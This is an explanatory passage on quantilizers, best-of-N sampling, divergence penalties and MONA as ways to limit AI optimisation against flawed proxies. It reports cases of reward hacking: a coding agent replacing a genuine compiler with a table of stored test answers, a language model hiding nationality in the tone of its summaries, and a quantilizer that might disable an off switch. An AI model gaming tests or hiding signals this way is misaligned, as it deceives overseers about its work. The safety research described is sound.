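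With q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes to choose the best-scoring action that the base distribution can produce. Designers can therefore use q to set the agent's behaviour anywhere between imitation and maximisation. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on an online forum, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

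### The limit on hidden costs

The guarantee rests on one inequality. For every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q.

The two sides are equal for actions above the cut-off, and the left side is zero for actions below it. The action at the cut-off receives the remaining probability. This action and those above it make up at least q of the base distribution, so giving it the full D(a) ÷ q would bring the total probability to at least 1. The remainder it receives is therefore at most D(a) ÷ q.

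Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of each action, which may be zero but not negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) ÷ q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The last sum is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if the designers do not know what the hidden costs are or which actions carry them.

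The same limit applies to the chance of a disaster. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. The limit also applies to the chance of handing control to a maximiser, provided the base distribution seldom does so.

### One bad plan in a hundred

Suppose an agent has 100 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. Their scores run from 1 to 100, and the top-scoring plan has a hidden loss of 1,000.

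| Agent | Average score | Expected hidden loss | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 50.5 | 10 | 40.5 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 75.5 | 20 | 55.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 95.5 | 100 | −4.5 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The 0.1-quantilizer picks among ten plans, so it chooses the bad one a tenth of the time, which is the worst case the guarantee allows. If the lowest-scoring plan had the hidden loss instead, both quantilizers would avoid it. If every plan had a hidden loss of 10, every agent would lose 10.

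The guarantee covers only the average loss. One time in ten, the 0.1-quantilizer loses the full 1,000, and if that loss ended the project, there would be no later runs over which losses could average out.

Lowering q can help or hurt. In this example, the average true value peaks at about 55.8, when q is 0.45. With a larger q the agent picks too many mediocre plans, and with a smaller q it picks the bad plan too often. If every high-scoring plan were harmful, no value of q would make the score worth pursuing.

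### Why no other rule scores higher

Taylor proved that no rule can offer the same protection and score better. If a rule P keeps its expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution D, whatever the costs are, this bound must hold even when a single action a costs 1 and all the others cost nothing. The rule's expected cost is then P(a) and the base distribution's is D(a), so P(a) can be at most D(a) ÷ q.

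This argument applies to every action, so each action's probability has a ceiling. To get the highest average score, the designers should give the best action as much probability as its ceiling allows, then do the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer, and any other division would give a lower-scoring action some probability that a higher-scoring one could have had.

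The ceilings hold only if the agent picks at random. An agent that always carries out the same one of the 100 plans makes that plan 100 times more likely than under the base distribution, so its hidden loss can be 100 times as large. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, points out that many methods that look like compromises have this problem. One example is an agent that chooses the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. If actions vary continuously, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so this agent's hidden loss has no limit.

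### A proxy that is accurate on average

The guarantee has a second interpretation, in which the designers trust their proxy objective only on ordinary actions. Let U be the proxy score and V the true value, and suppose the two differ by at most k when averaged over the base distribution.

An imaginary adversary may now choose V to hurt the agent as much as possible, as long as this average stays within k. The adversary's best move is to put the whole error on the action whose probability the agent has raised most, relative to the base. An agent with rule P can therefore count on an average true value of

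(average of U under P) − k × (largest value of P(a) ÷ D(a)).

For any given value of that largest ratio, a quantilizer has the highest average score, so the rule with the best guarantee is always a quantilizer. In the 100-plan example, k is 10 and the best choice is again q = 0.45. If doing nothing is worth zero, an agent should act only when its guarantee is positive, so an agent that had to use q = 0.1 should do nothing.

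This interpretation gives designers a way to choose q. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes testing the proxy on examples held back from training, deriving a limit on its average error, and calculating from that limit how hard the agent may optimise. This is difficult when errors are large but rare, because the test can miss them. If the designers drew 20 plans at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, they would miss the bad one about 82% of the time and conclude that the proxy was perfect.

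Designers may also question whether to plan for the errors an adversary would choose when there is no adversary. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however small the error allowed in a proxy, a catastrophic proxy can still meet that limit. But it adds that the catastrophic proxy in the proof is not particularly natural, and that when a proxy has to meet a strict standard of accuracy, the most natural candidates should be well aligned. However, because of the optimiser's curse, the actions that a search selects are more likely to be ones whose value has been overestimated.

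*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simpler case, in which an agent observes false rewards in some states. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. If 100 states reach the threshold and two of them are corrupt, the agent has a 2% chance of ending up in a corrupt one, whereas a maximiser would choose a corrupt state if its false reward were the highest. The method works well when good states with high rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

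### Why the top is not cut off as well

If exploits tend to have the very highest scores, it seems sensible to discard the top-scoring options too and pick from, say, the 90th to the 99th percentile. Whether this helps depends on what the designers know.

Taylor assumes that only the average hidden cost of the base distribution is known, and that any action might carry that cost. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer drops the top plan of the 100 and picks among the nine below it. Each now has a probability of 1/9, so a loss of 1,000 on any one of them would mean an average loss of 111 instead of 100. The average score also falls, from 95.5 to 95. Adding the next plan down would restore the old limit of 100 but lower the average score to 94.5. Either way, the quantilizer scores lower on average and its guarantee is no better.

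If the designers know that the top plan is the bad one, they should discard it. Less certain knowledge can justify the same step. Gillen measures accuracy differently, by how much probability the agent assigns to people's true values. Under this measure, the best rule sometimes excludes the top-ranked plans, where the estimates are too noisy.

Designers who knew the exact distributions of the true values and the errors could calculate the best percentile to pick and would not need to choose at random. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a slight mistake about either distribution can shift that percentile a lot. A quantilizer gives up some performance but does not require this knowledge.

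### Hidden gains as well as hidden costs

So far, the hidden part of an action's value could only make things worse. Carey removes this restriction with what he calls a robust reward problem, in which an action's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward I, which it can't. The implicit reward can be positive or, when there is a hidden cost, negative.

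The agent also has human demonstrations, whose average implicit reward is at least −k. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then show them by example. Carey asks which rule guarantees the best performance when the implicit reward could be anything that meets this condition. The answer depends on whether there is a limit, labelled c in the table, on hidden gains or losses.

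| Hidden gains | Hidden losses | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most c | unlimited | quantilizing | average U of the quantilizer − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| unlimited | at most c | maximising or imitating | highest U − c, or average U of the demonstrations − k |
| unlimited | unlimited | imitating | average U of the demonstrations − k |

Taylor's original result is the first row with c = 0. The extra term appears because gains on some actions can partly offset a larger loss on another when losses are averaged. If 99 of the 100 plans each have a hidden gain of 5, the top plan can have a hidden loss of 1,495 while the average loss stays at 10. The 0.1-quantilizer then loses 145 on average instead of 100.

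When hidden losses have a limit but gains do not, a quantilizer with q between 0 and 1 is never the best choice. If a hidden loss can't exceed 20, the maximiser guarantees at least 80, while imitation guarantees only 40.5. If the limit is 1,000, imitation guarantees more. For any rule in between, the adversary can put the maximum loss on the actions the rule favours and balance it with large gains on an action the rule neglects. Its guarantee is then at best a weighted average of the maximiser's and imitation's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

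If hidden gains and losses can be any size, only imitating the base distribution is safe. Suppose the top-ranked plan has a hidden loss of a million and the bottom-ranked plan has a hidden gain of a million. These cancel out in the base distribution, but a 0.1-quantilizer picks the top plan a tenth of the time and never picks the bottom one, so it loses 100,000 on average. Larger hidden values would increase this loss without limit.

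This case matters because ordinary actions can have large effects that nobody foresees. Someone who leaves home a minute late may cause a car accident or avoid one. People can't tell which, so the harms and benefits roughly cancel over many such choices. But if half of all ordinary actions carried a hidden loss of 1,000 and the other half a hidden gain of 1,000, and the score happened to favour the harmful half, a 0.1-quantilizer could lose 1,000 every time, while a person acting normally would break even on average. Counting only the losses, the base distribution has an expected hidden loss of 500. Taylor's inequality still holds, but it only limits the quantilizer's expected loss to ten times that amount, or 5,000, so it doesn't rule out this outcome.

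Quantilizing therefore suits limited tasks better than open-ended ones. Doing somewhat better than a person must be enough, the score or the demonstrations must cover everything important, and the agent must not crowd out large benefits that nobody has noticed. The guarantee may be stricter than practice requires, though, since quantilizers in Carey's experiments beat maximisers even on tasks where the theory offered no guarantee.

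### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee compares the agent with its base distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. If a humanoid robot has to make coffee and its base distribution consists of random motor commands, almost every action leaves it twitching on the floor. Only an extremely small q would produce any coffee, and 1/q would then be so large that the limit on hidden costs would be useless. If the base distribution instead comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a q of 0.25 is enough to do better than they do.

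Designers would usually have to learn from data how people act, and a learned model can be too accurate or too inaccurate to use in a quantilizer. A nearly perfect model might predict that a person will almost certainly take one action, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. Designers might restore some variety by varying details that should not matter, such as the order in which the person sees the options.

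In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study agents that are penalised during training for straying from a model of trusted human behaviour. They describe this approach as closely related to quantilizing. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the agent's actions, the logarithm of the agent's probability for an action divided by the model's. For a quantilizer based on the same model, this divergence is at most log(1/q), because the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the model does.

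A model of human behaviour should not rule out an action merely because it is absent from the training data. In an unfamiliar situation, the model therefore gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and an agent seeking a high score can amplify that probability. Suppose nobody in the training data would disable the off switch, but the model gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer may then disable the switch with a probability of 1 in 10.

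Cohen and colleagues prove that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible score while staying close to the model. How close it stays depends mainly on how briefly the score and the event can be described, not on how safe the people were. More data helps extremely slowly, because fairly simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The proof concerns an idealised learner that no computer can run exactly, so it does not show how large the effect is in real systems.

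Cohen and colleagues also propose a remedy, a pessimistic model that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any still-plausible explanation of the person's behaviour. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the model never overstates how likely the person is to do something. If a quantilizer kept each action's probability within 1/q times this lower figure, that probability would also be within 1/q times the person's real one, so Taylor's guarantee would still hold. The pessimistic probabilities generally add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help when it has no permitted action. They leave open how to compute such a model in practice.

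### Repeated decisions

An agent usually makes many decisions, and the guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each one separately. Taylor illustrates this with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution draws both numbers uniformly from that range.

With q = 0.125, an agent that treats the games separately names two numbers between 0.875 and 1. An agent that quantilizes the pair together picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. Treating the games separately earns more on average, 1.875 compared with about 1.67.

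Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. Under the base distribution, this happens once in 64 times. The agent that chooses the numbers separately causes harm every time, so its expected harm is 64 times that of the base. The agent that quantilizes the pair causes harm one time in eight, so its expected harm is 8 times that of the base, the maximum of 1/q that the guarantee allows. The gap grows with every further decision. Over ten decisions with q = 0.1, the factor for the agent that chooses separately could reach ten billion.

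Making the choices separately is safe if the total hidden cost is the sum of each decision's cost, because each cost, and therefore the total, grows by a factor of at most 1/q. But the cost can also depend on the combination of decisions. In another of Taylor's examples, an AI system buys or sells one Google share every minute, and the base distribution is a fair coin toss. Unknown to anyone, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the resulting sequence as a program after a million minutes. If the sequence happened to encode a dangerous AI, the computer would start it.

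Each trade in that sequence is only twice as likely as under the base distribution, so checking trades one at a time would find nothing alarming. The whole sequence has a base probability of one in 2 to the power of a million. The example shows that a limit on each decision does not rule out such a program, though Taylor does not suggest that an agent quantilizing each trade for profit would write one.

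Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, extended quantilizing in 2018 to an agent that moves through a finite set of states, collecting a reward in each. The hidden cost is a penalty attached to each state. What matters is then how much of its time the agent spends in a state compared with the base policy, with later time counting for less. Kosoy's agent maximises

average reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the base policy's time there),

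where η (eta) is the average hidden penalty under the base policy. If η is 2 and the agent spends up to five times as long as the base policy in some state, it can count on its average reward minus 10.

Kosoy proved that, with the usual form of discounting, the agent needs to know only its current state to follow the best such policy, and that a computer can find the policy in a reasonable time. This is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximisation. But Kosoy assumes that each state has its own penalty, regardless of how the agent got there or what else it has done. The share-trading example breaks this assumption. The designers could restore it by including the recorded file in the state, but a million-bit file has 2 to the power of a million possible contents, too many for any computer to work through.

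Quantilizing whole plans instead keeps the 1/q limit however the costs interact. Picking a complete plan at once is impractical for long tasks, so Gillen suggests working out the right distribution over whole plans and then drawing one action at a time, each conditional on those before it. One reader of Gillen's post doubted that real problems often split up exactly this way.

### How many bits of choice a quantilizer has

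Critics argue that quantilizers repeat an old idea, which is to control an AI by restricting its output. They say a q-quantilizer is roughly a perfect optimiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, where each bit is one choice between two options. The limit is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. AI safety researchers had already considered restricting output and found it unsatisfactory, so the critics see little reason to expect more from quantilizers.

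In a long, fixed list of random plans, about one in every 1/q belongs to the best fraction q, so an optimiser needs roughly log₂(1/q) bits to give the position of one of these. Conversely, a plan that takes n bits to describe should turn up about once in 2ⁿ random plans, so a quantilizer with q somewhat below 2⁻ⁿ will do at least as well as that plan.

The first half of the argument holds for any base distribution and favours the quantilizer. An optimiser that chooses the best of 100 plans drawn from the base distribution uses 6.6 bits. Any given plan is at most 100 times as likely to appear among 100 draws as in a single draw, so the optimiser has the same guarantee as a 0.01-quantilizer. In the example with one bad plan, choosing the best of ten random draws gives an expected loss of about 96, close to the 0.1-quantilizer's 100.

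The second half also assumes that plans with short descriptions are common in the base distribution. This is plausible if the agent picks random computer programs, but not if it copies people. A short program might describe how to seize a factory, but people asked to paint a car almost never seize one. An optimiser that may send any 6.6-bit message has no guarantee, because its designers may not know what each message will cause. A quantilizer uses its bits only to choose among actions from a distribution the designers trust.

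The two designs could also differ in how they reach the same output. A powerful search might affect the world through something other than its official output, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the hardware it runs on. Neither the count of bits nor Taylor's inequality covers this.

The objection is stronger when it concerns usefulness. Gillen roughly estimates that a 0.001-quantilizer based on human actions is about as capable as one person in a thousand. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) considers applying the method to AI models that already imitate people, and concludes that it gains few bits of optimisation for the resources it uses, so developers would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer. Others reply that quantilizers were meant to get more done than imitation can while staying safer than an unrestricted search, not to be safer than imitation.

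Halving q doubles the limit on hidden harm. If only one human attempt in a million succeeds at a task, q has to be about one in a million for the agent to succeed reliably, and the guarantee then allows up to about a million times the hidden harm of the base distribution.

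## Tests of limited optimisation in learning systems

The quantilizer guarantee depends on the agent drawing exactly from its base distribution. An agent that learns from examples can only approximate that distribution, so only experiments can show how well the method works in practice.

### Quantilizers in three games

In 2019, Carey altered three games that researchers often use to test learning agents. In each one, the agent saw a proxy objective that differed from the true objective.

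| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy objective | True objective | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finish quickly | Stay on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | Lean and fall over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | Trap the ball between two bumpers |

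Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations by proxy score, keeping the best fraction q and training a neural network to imitate those. Values of q ranged from 0.5 to 0.01. For comparison, one agent imitated all the demonstrations, and another used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to maximise the proxy score.

The maximiser found the exploit in every game, earning a high proxy score but doing badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers always beat it. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation, but those with a larger q were not. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

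Under the theory, the results should have been best in Video Pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. A shortage of data may partly explain the difference. With q = 0.01, the agent learns from about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, but from only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

Few researchers seem to have tested quantilizers directly since then. Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the AI Safety Camp research programme, describes how to build one with modern reinforcement learning but reports no results. In the simplest version, the designers cap the total reward near a chosen level, so the agent gains almost nothing by exceeding it. Kolb warns that when chance affects the outcome, the agent may start to seek or avoid risks. Most of the newer evidence comes from a related technique that developers already use to get better answers from language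 models.

### Best-of-N sampling

A language model produces answers by random sampling, so it can answer the same question in many ways. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model serves as the base distribution, and the reward model's score serves as the proxy objective.

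As with the best of 100 random plans earlier, the number of draws limits how far the result can depart from the base distribution. An answer to which the language model gives probability p appears among the N draws with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ N × p.

Best-of-N therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

The two methods use this limit differently. Let u be the share of the base distribution that an answer scores higher than. The probability that all N draws rank below u is uᴺ, so best-of-N multiplies the answer's base probability by the derivative of uᴺ, which is N × uᴺ⁻¹. With ten draws, this factor is 10 at the very top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A 0.1-quantilizer applies a factor of 10 to every answer in the top tenth and zero to the rest.

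On average, the best of ten draws beats 91% of the base distribution, while the 0.1-quantilizer's choice beats 95%. Best-of-N needs 19 draws to reach 95%, and its expected hidden harm can then be up to 19 times that of the base distribution, compared with up to 10 times for the quantilizer. This fits Taylor's proof that no rule with the same guarantee scores higher than a quantilizer.

### How quality rises and then falls

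The earlier example with 100 plans, where the top-scoring plan has a hidden loss of 1,000, shows what happens as N grows.

| N | Average score | Expected hidden loss | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 10 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 20 | 47.3 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 30 | 45.8 |
| 10 | 91.4 | 96 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 634 | −534.5 |

The first extra draw mostly replaces mediocre plans with better ones. Later draws add less and less to the score, while the chance of finding the bad plan keeps growing.

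Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported this rise and fall in language models in 2023. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites another 2023 experiment, by Yann Dubois and colleagues, in which performance fell once N exceeded 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about how often human annotators disagree.

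*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average true quality can change direction at most once as the number of draws, N, grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Quality therefore may never fall, but if it rises and then falls, more draws cannot raise it again.

In a more recent test, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and everyday-language instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator scored each one for safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues then introduced errors into the simulator, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres or making the arm respond too strongly.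 They ran each of 60 tasks ten times per setting.

| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Runs that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, flawed simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| N = 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Even with a flawed simulator, choosing among 75 movements was slightly better than not choosing at all, but it lost most of the safety benefit. Some tasks went much worse: in one group with simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 movements to 70% with 75, while violations rose from 10% to 18%. These figures are not typical, because Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups for showing the effect strongly.

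A safety filter would not have solved the problem. In tests where the simulator misplaced objects, the researchers applied a rule that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe movements that got past this rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger search finds more movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe.

### Softer ways to choose

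Soft best-of-N draws N answers but does not always keep the top one. It chooses each answer with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × score).

If λ (lambda) is zero, every draw is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers from a small language model, using a proxy score they had made misleading for the top few per cent. Even when the score was wrong only for the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws onwards.

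Finding the best λ required true scores for a sample of answers. Developers can sometimes get these from a slower, more reliable judge, but no such judge exists for harms that nobody has thought of.

Soft selection helped the robots modestly. With 75 candidates and an arm that responded too weakly in the simulator, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When objects were misplaced in the simulator, safe completion rose by only 1.3 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, and no single setting was best for every kind of simulator error.

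Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a rule that amounts to a quantilizer, although they do not cite Taylor. A developer draws N answers and picks one at random from the best N/M. If M = 10, the developer picks from the top 100 of 1,000 draws or the top 1,000 of 10,000, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be in a single draw. Sriraman and Block prove an upper bound on the rule's shortfall that does not get worse as N grows.

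Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the chosen answer to one from the base model. A disastrous answer and a slightly clumsy one both count as a single loss, so a good win rate is little evidence against rare catastrophes. They also prove that ordinary best-of-N does about as well as any method if the developer picks the right N, but they ran no experiments.

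Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure average true reward instead, so the size of a mistake matters. They prove that best-of-N can fall well short of the best achievable result, and propose a method that penalises making an answer much more likely than it is under the base model. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's accuracy levelled off. Sriraman and Block note that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than this method in practice. Softer rules are therefore most useful to developers who can't tell which N works best.

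A developer can also improve the score itself, for example by combining several reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged. Developers can instead train a model towards a high score and penalise it for departing from a trusted base policy. They commonly use the KL divergence as this penalty when they train language models on human feedback.

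In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and achieving less true reward than the base policy did.

They recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. For each situation and action, it takes the ratio of the agent's time there to the base policy's time, subtracts 1 and squares the result. The divergence is the average of these squares over the base policy's behaviour. The agent then maximises

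average proxy reward − λ × √χ²,

where λ can be smaller if the proxy and true rewards are more strongly correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward.

The penalty compares the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. A driver who turns the wheel slightly too far at every moment takes nearly normal actions but ends up off the road. In tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and a language model, penalties on situations gave higher true reward than penalties on actions alone. The χ² version was less sensitive to the choice of λ than the KL version.

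A penalty on average departure from the base distribution does not protect against rare disasters the way a quantilizer does. A 0.1-quantilizer has a χ² divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of about 2.3 from that distribution. Another agent allowed the same divergence could use all of it on one action with a base probability of one in a million.

| Limit | Highest possible probability of that action |
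|---|---|
| No action more than 10 times as likely | 1 in 100,000 |
| χ² at most 9 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| KL at most 2.3 | About 1 in 5 |

The χ² limit works well if hidden costs do not vary too much, because the agent's average hidden cost can exceed the base distribution's by at most √χ² standard deviations, or three in this example. If the rare action has a hidden cost of a million and all others have none, the base distribution's average is 1 but its standard deviation is about 1,000. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most 10, while the χ² limit allows about 3,000. A penalty, unlike a fixed limit, also lets an agent depart further from the base distribution if the proxy reward for doing so is high enough.

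Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent for the worst true reward that still has a correlation of r with the proxy. Let s be the agent's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the base policy's average. On the same scale, the worst possible change in true reward is

r × s − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − s²).

The first term is the part of the true reward that follows the proxy. The second assumes that everything else turns out as badly as possible for the agent. It subtracts s² because the agent must depart from the base policy by at least that much to earn its proxy reward.

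This formula also shows how good a proxy must be for quantilizing to be safe. If proxy scores are spread evenly over the base distribution, a 0.5-quantilizer is certain to do at least as well as the base distribution when the correlation r is 0.5 or more. A 0.1-quantilizer needs an r of about 0.85, and a 0.01-quantilizer needs about 0.985.

In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' agents did better in the worst case than agents with the earlier penalty, and about as well on the true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising, because the agents were trained to maximise worst-case reward. Agents with the earlier penalty still entered situations that the base policy never reached, because the network that estimated the ratios had too little training. More training reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues had no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one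 with the best worst-case result.

### Coding agents and longer searches

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when capable coding agents work towards a score for hours. Its 30 programming tasks range from a data-file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a set of tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the instructions required. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible score overstates the quality of the program.

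Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but many scored far lower on the hidden ones. The gap grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

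Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores did not come from deliberate cheating. In a typical failure, an agent built a database whose functions worked individually but not in combination. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. More capable models had smaller gaps, which suggests that much of the problem was a lack of skill.

In one clear exploit, an agent that had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, instead stored the expected answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded the compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

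Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task. More optimisation therefore does not always lead to more exploitation, but a good visible score is weaker evidence of a good program on long tasks.

Training can have a larger effect than search. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by K. Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

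### Shortening the planning horizon

Some exploits take several steps, such as disabling a check first and profiting from it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for such plans by making the agent short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), the agent maximises only

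immediate reward + an overseer's approval of the step.

The overseer judges how useful each step looks for the future, without waiting to see what happens. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small commercial language model. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

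In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

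The approval must not depend on what happens next. When the researchers based it on the results of a fixed copy of the model finishing the task, the hidden signals returned. In a simple grid game, the approval still worked when it was quite inaccurate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested approval learned from data in that game. The agents did not learn the task well, but they had less training than in the original study, so it is unclear whether more training would restore their performance or bring the exploit back.

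MONA and quantilizing deal with different problems. A MONA agent still takes the highest-scoring step, so it will choose a one-step exploit every time if the overseer approves, while a quantilizer would choose it only some of the time. But quantilizing each step separately gives weak protection against harm that builds up over several steps, which MONA helps prevent. A designer could in principle combine them by quantilizing among steps according to their immediate reward and approval.

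Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. It prevents agents from learning good strategies that people don't understand, and they think better monitoring is enough for now. They developed MONA for future systems that could learn to evade monitoring.

### Use in frontier systems

In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* stated that most methods of limiting optimisation were untested in frontier systems, the most capable AI models. This still seems to be true of published work on quantilizers, soft selection and χ² penalties. Khalaf and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Khattar and colleagues used simulated robots. SpecBench tested leading coding agents, but did not try to limit how hard they optimised. AI companies may have run unpublished tests.

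Simpler methods are already common. Huang and colleagues report that developers of frontier models widely use best-of-N and similar techniques in training, and KL penalties are standard when models learn from human feedback. Developers use these methods largely to improve answers, so their popularity is not evidence that they prevent serious exploits.

In the compiler run, the search program always favoured the highest visible score, so it replaced a genuine compiler with a table of answers. Researchers could test limited optimisation directly by rerunning such searches with a rule that picks at random among the better programs, then comparing the results on the hidden tests. The SpecBench runs cost about $39,000 in total, so a small research group could afford the experiment.

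## A cost threshold and a probability quantile compared

Energy planners and quantilizers both accept less than the best score, but a planner fixes how much extra cost is acceptable, while a quantilizer fixes what share of ordinary actions to choose from. No published work seems to compare the two rules, so the derivations below are original except where a source is cited.

### One rule with two settings

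Let D be a base distribution over plans, such as the distribution of plans that experienced engineers would propose. As before, f* is the least cost and ε is the slack. A quantilizer can score each plan by its negative cost, so that cheaper plans rank higher.

Suppose a planner draws plans from D one at a time and stops at the first that costs no more than (1 + ε)f*. Write q for the share of the base distribution that lies within this budget:

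q = D(near-optimal set).

The planner selects each near-optimal plan x with probability D(x) ÷ q and never selects any other plan. The near-optimal set contains every plan up to the cost limit, so it is the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution. The planner is therefore quantilizing, and Taylor's guarantee limits the expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If 30% of the engineers' proposals lie within the slack, 1/q is about 3.3.

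Sriraman and Block prove a similar equivalence for language models. They penalise a rule for making answers more than M times as likely as the base model does, and look for the rule with the highest score after the penalty. The best rule draws answers from the base model and accepts only those above a score threshold that a fraction 1/M of the model's answers reach.

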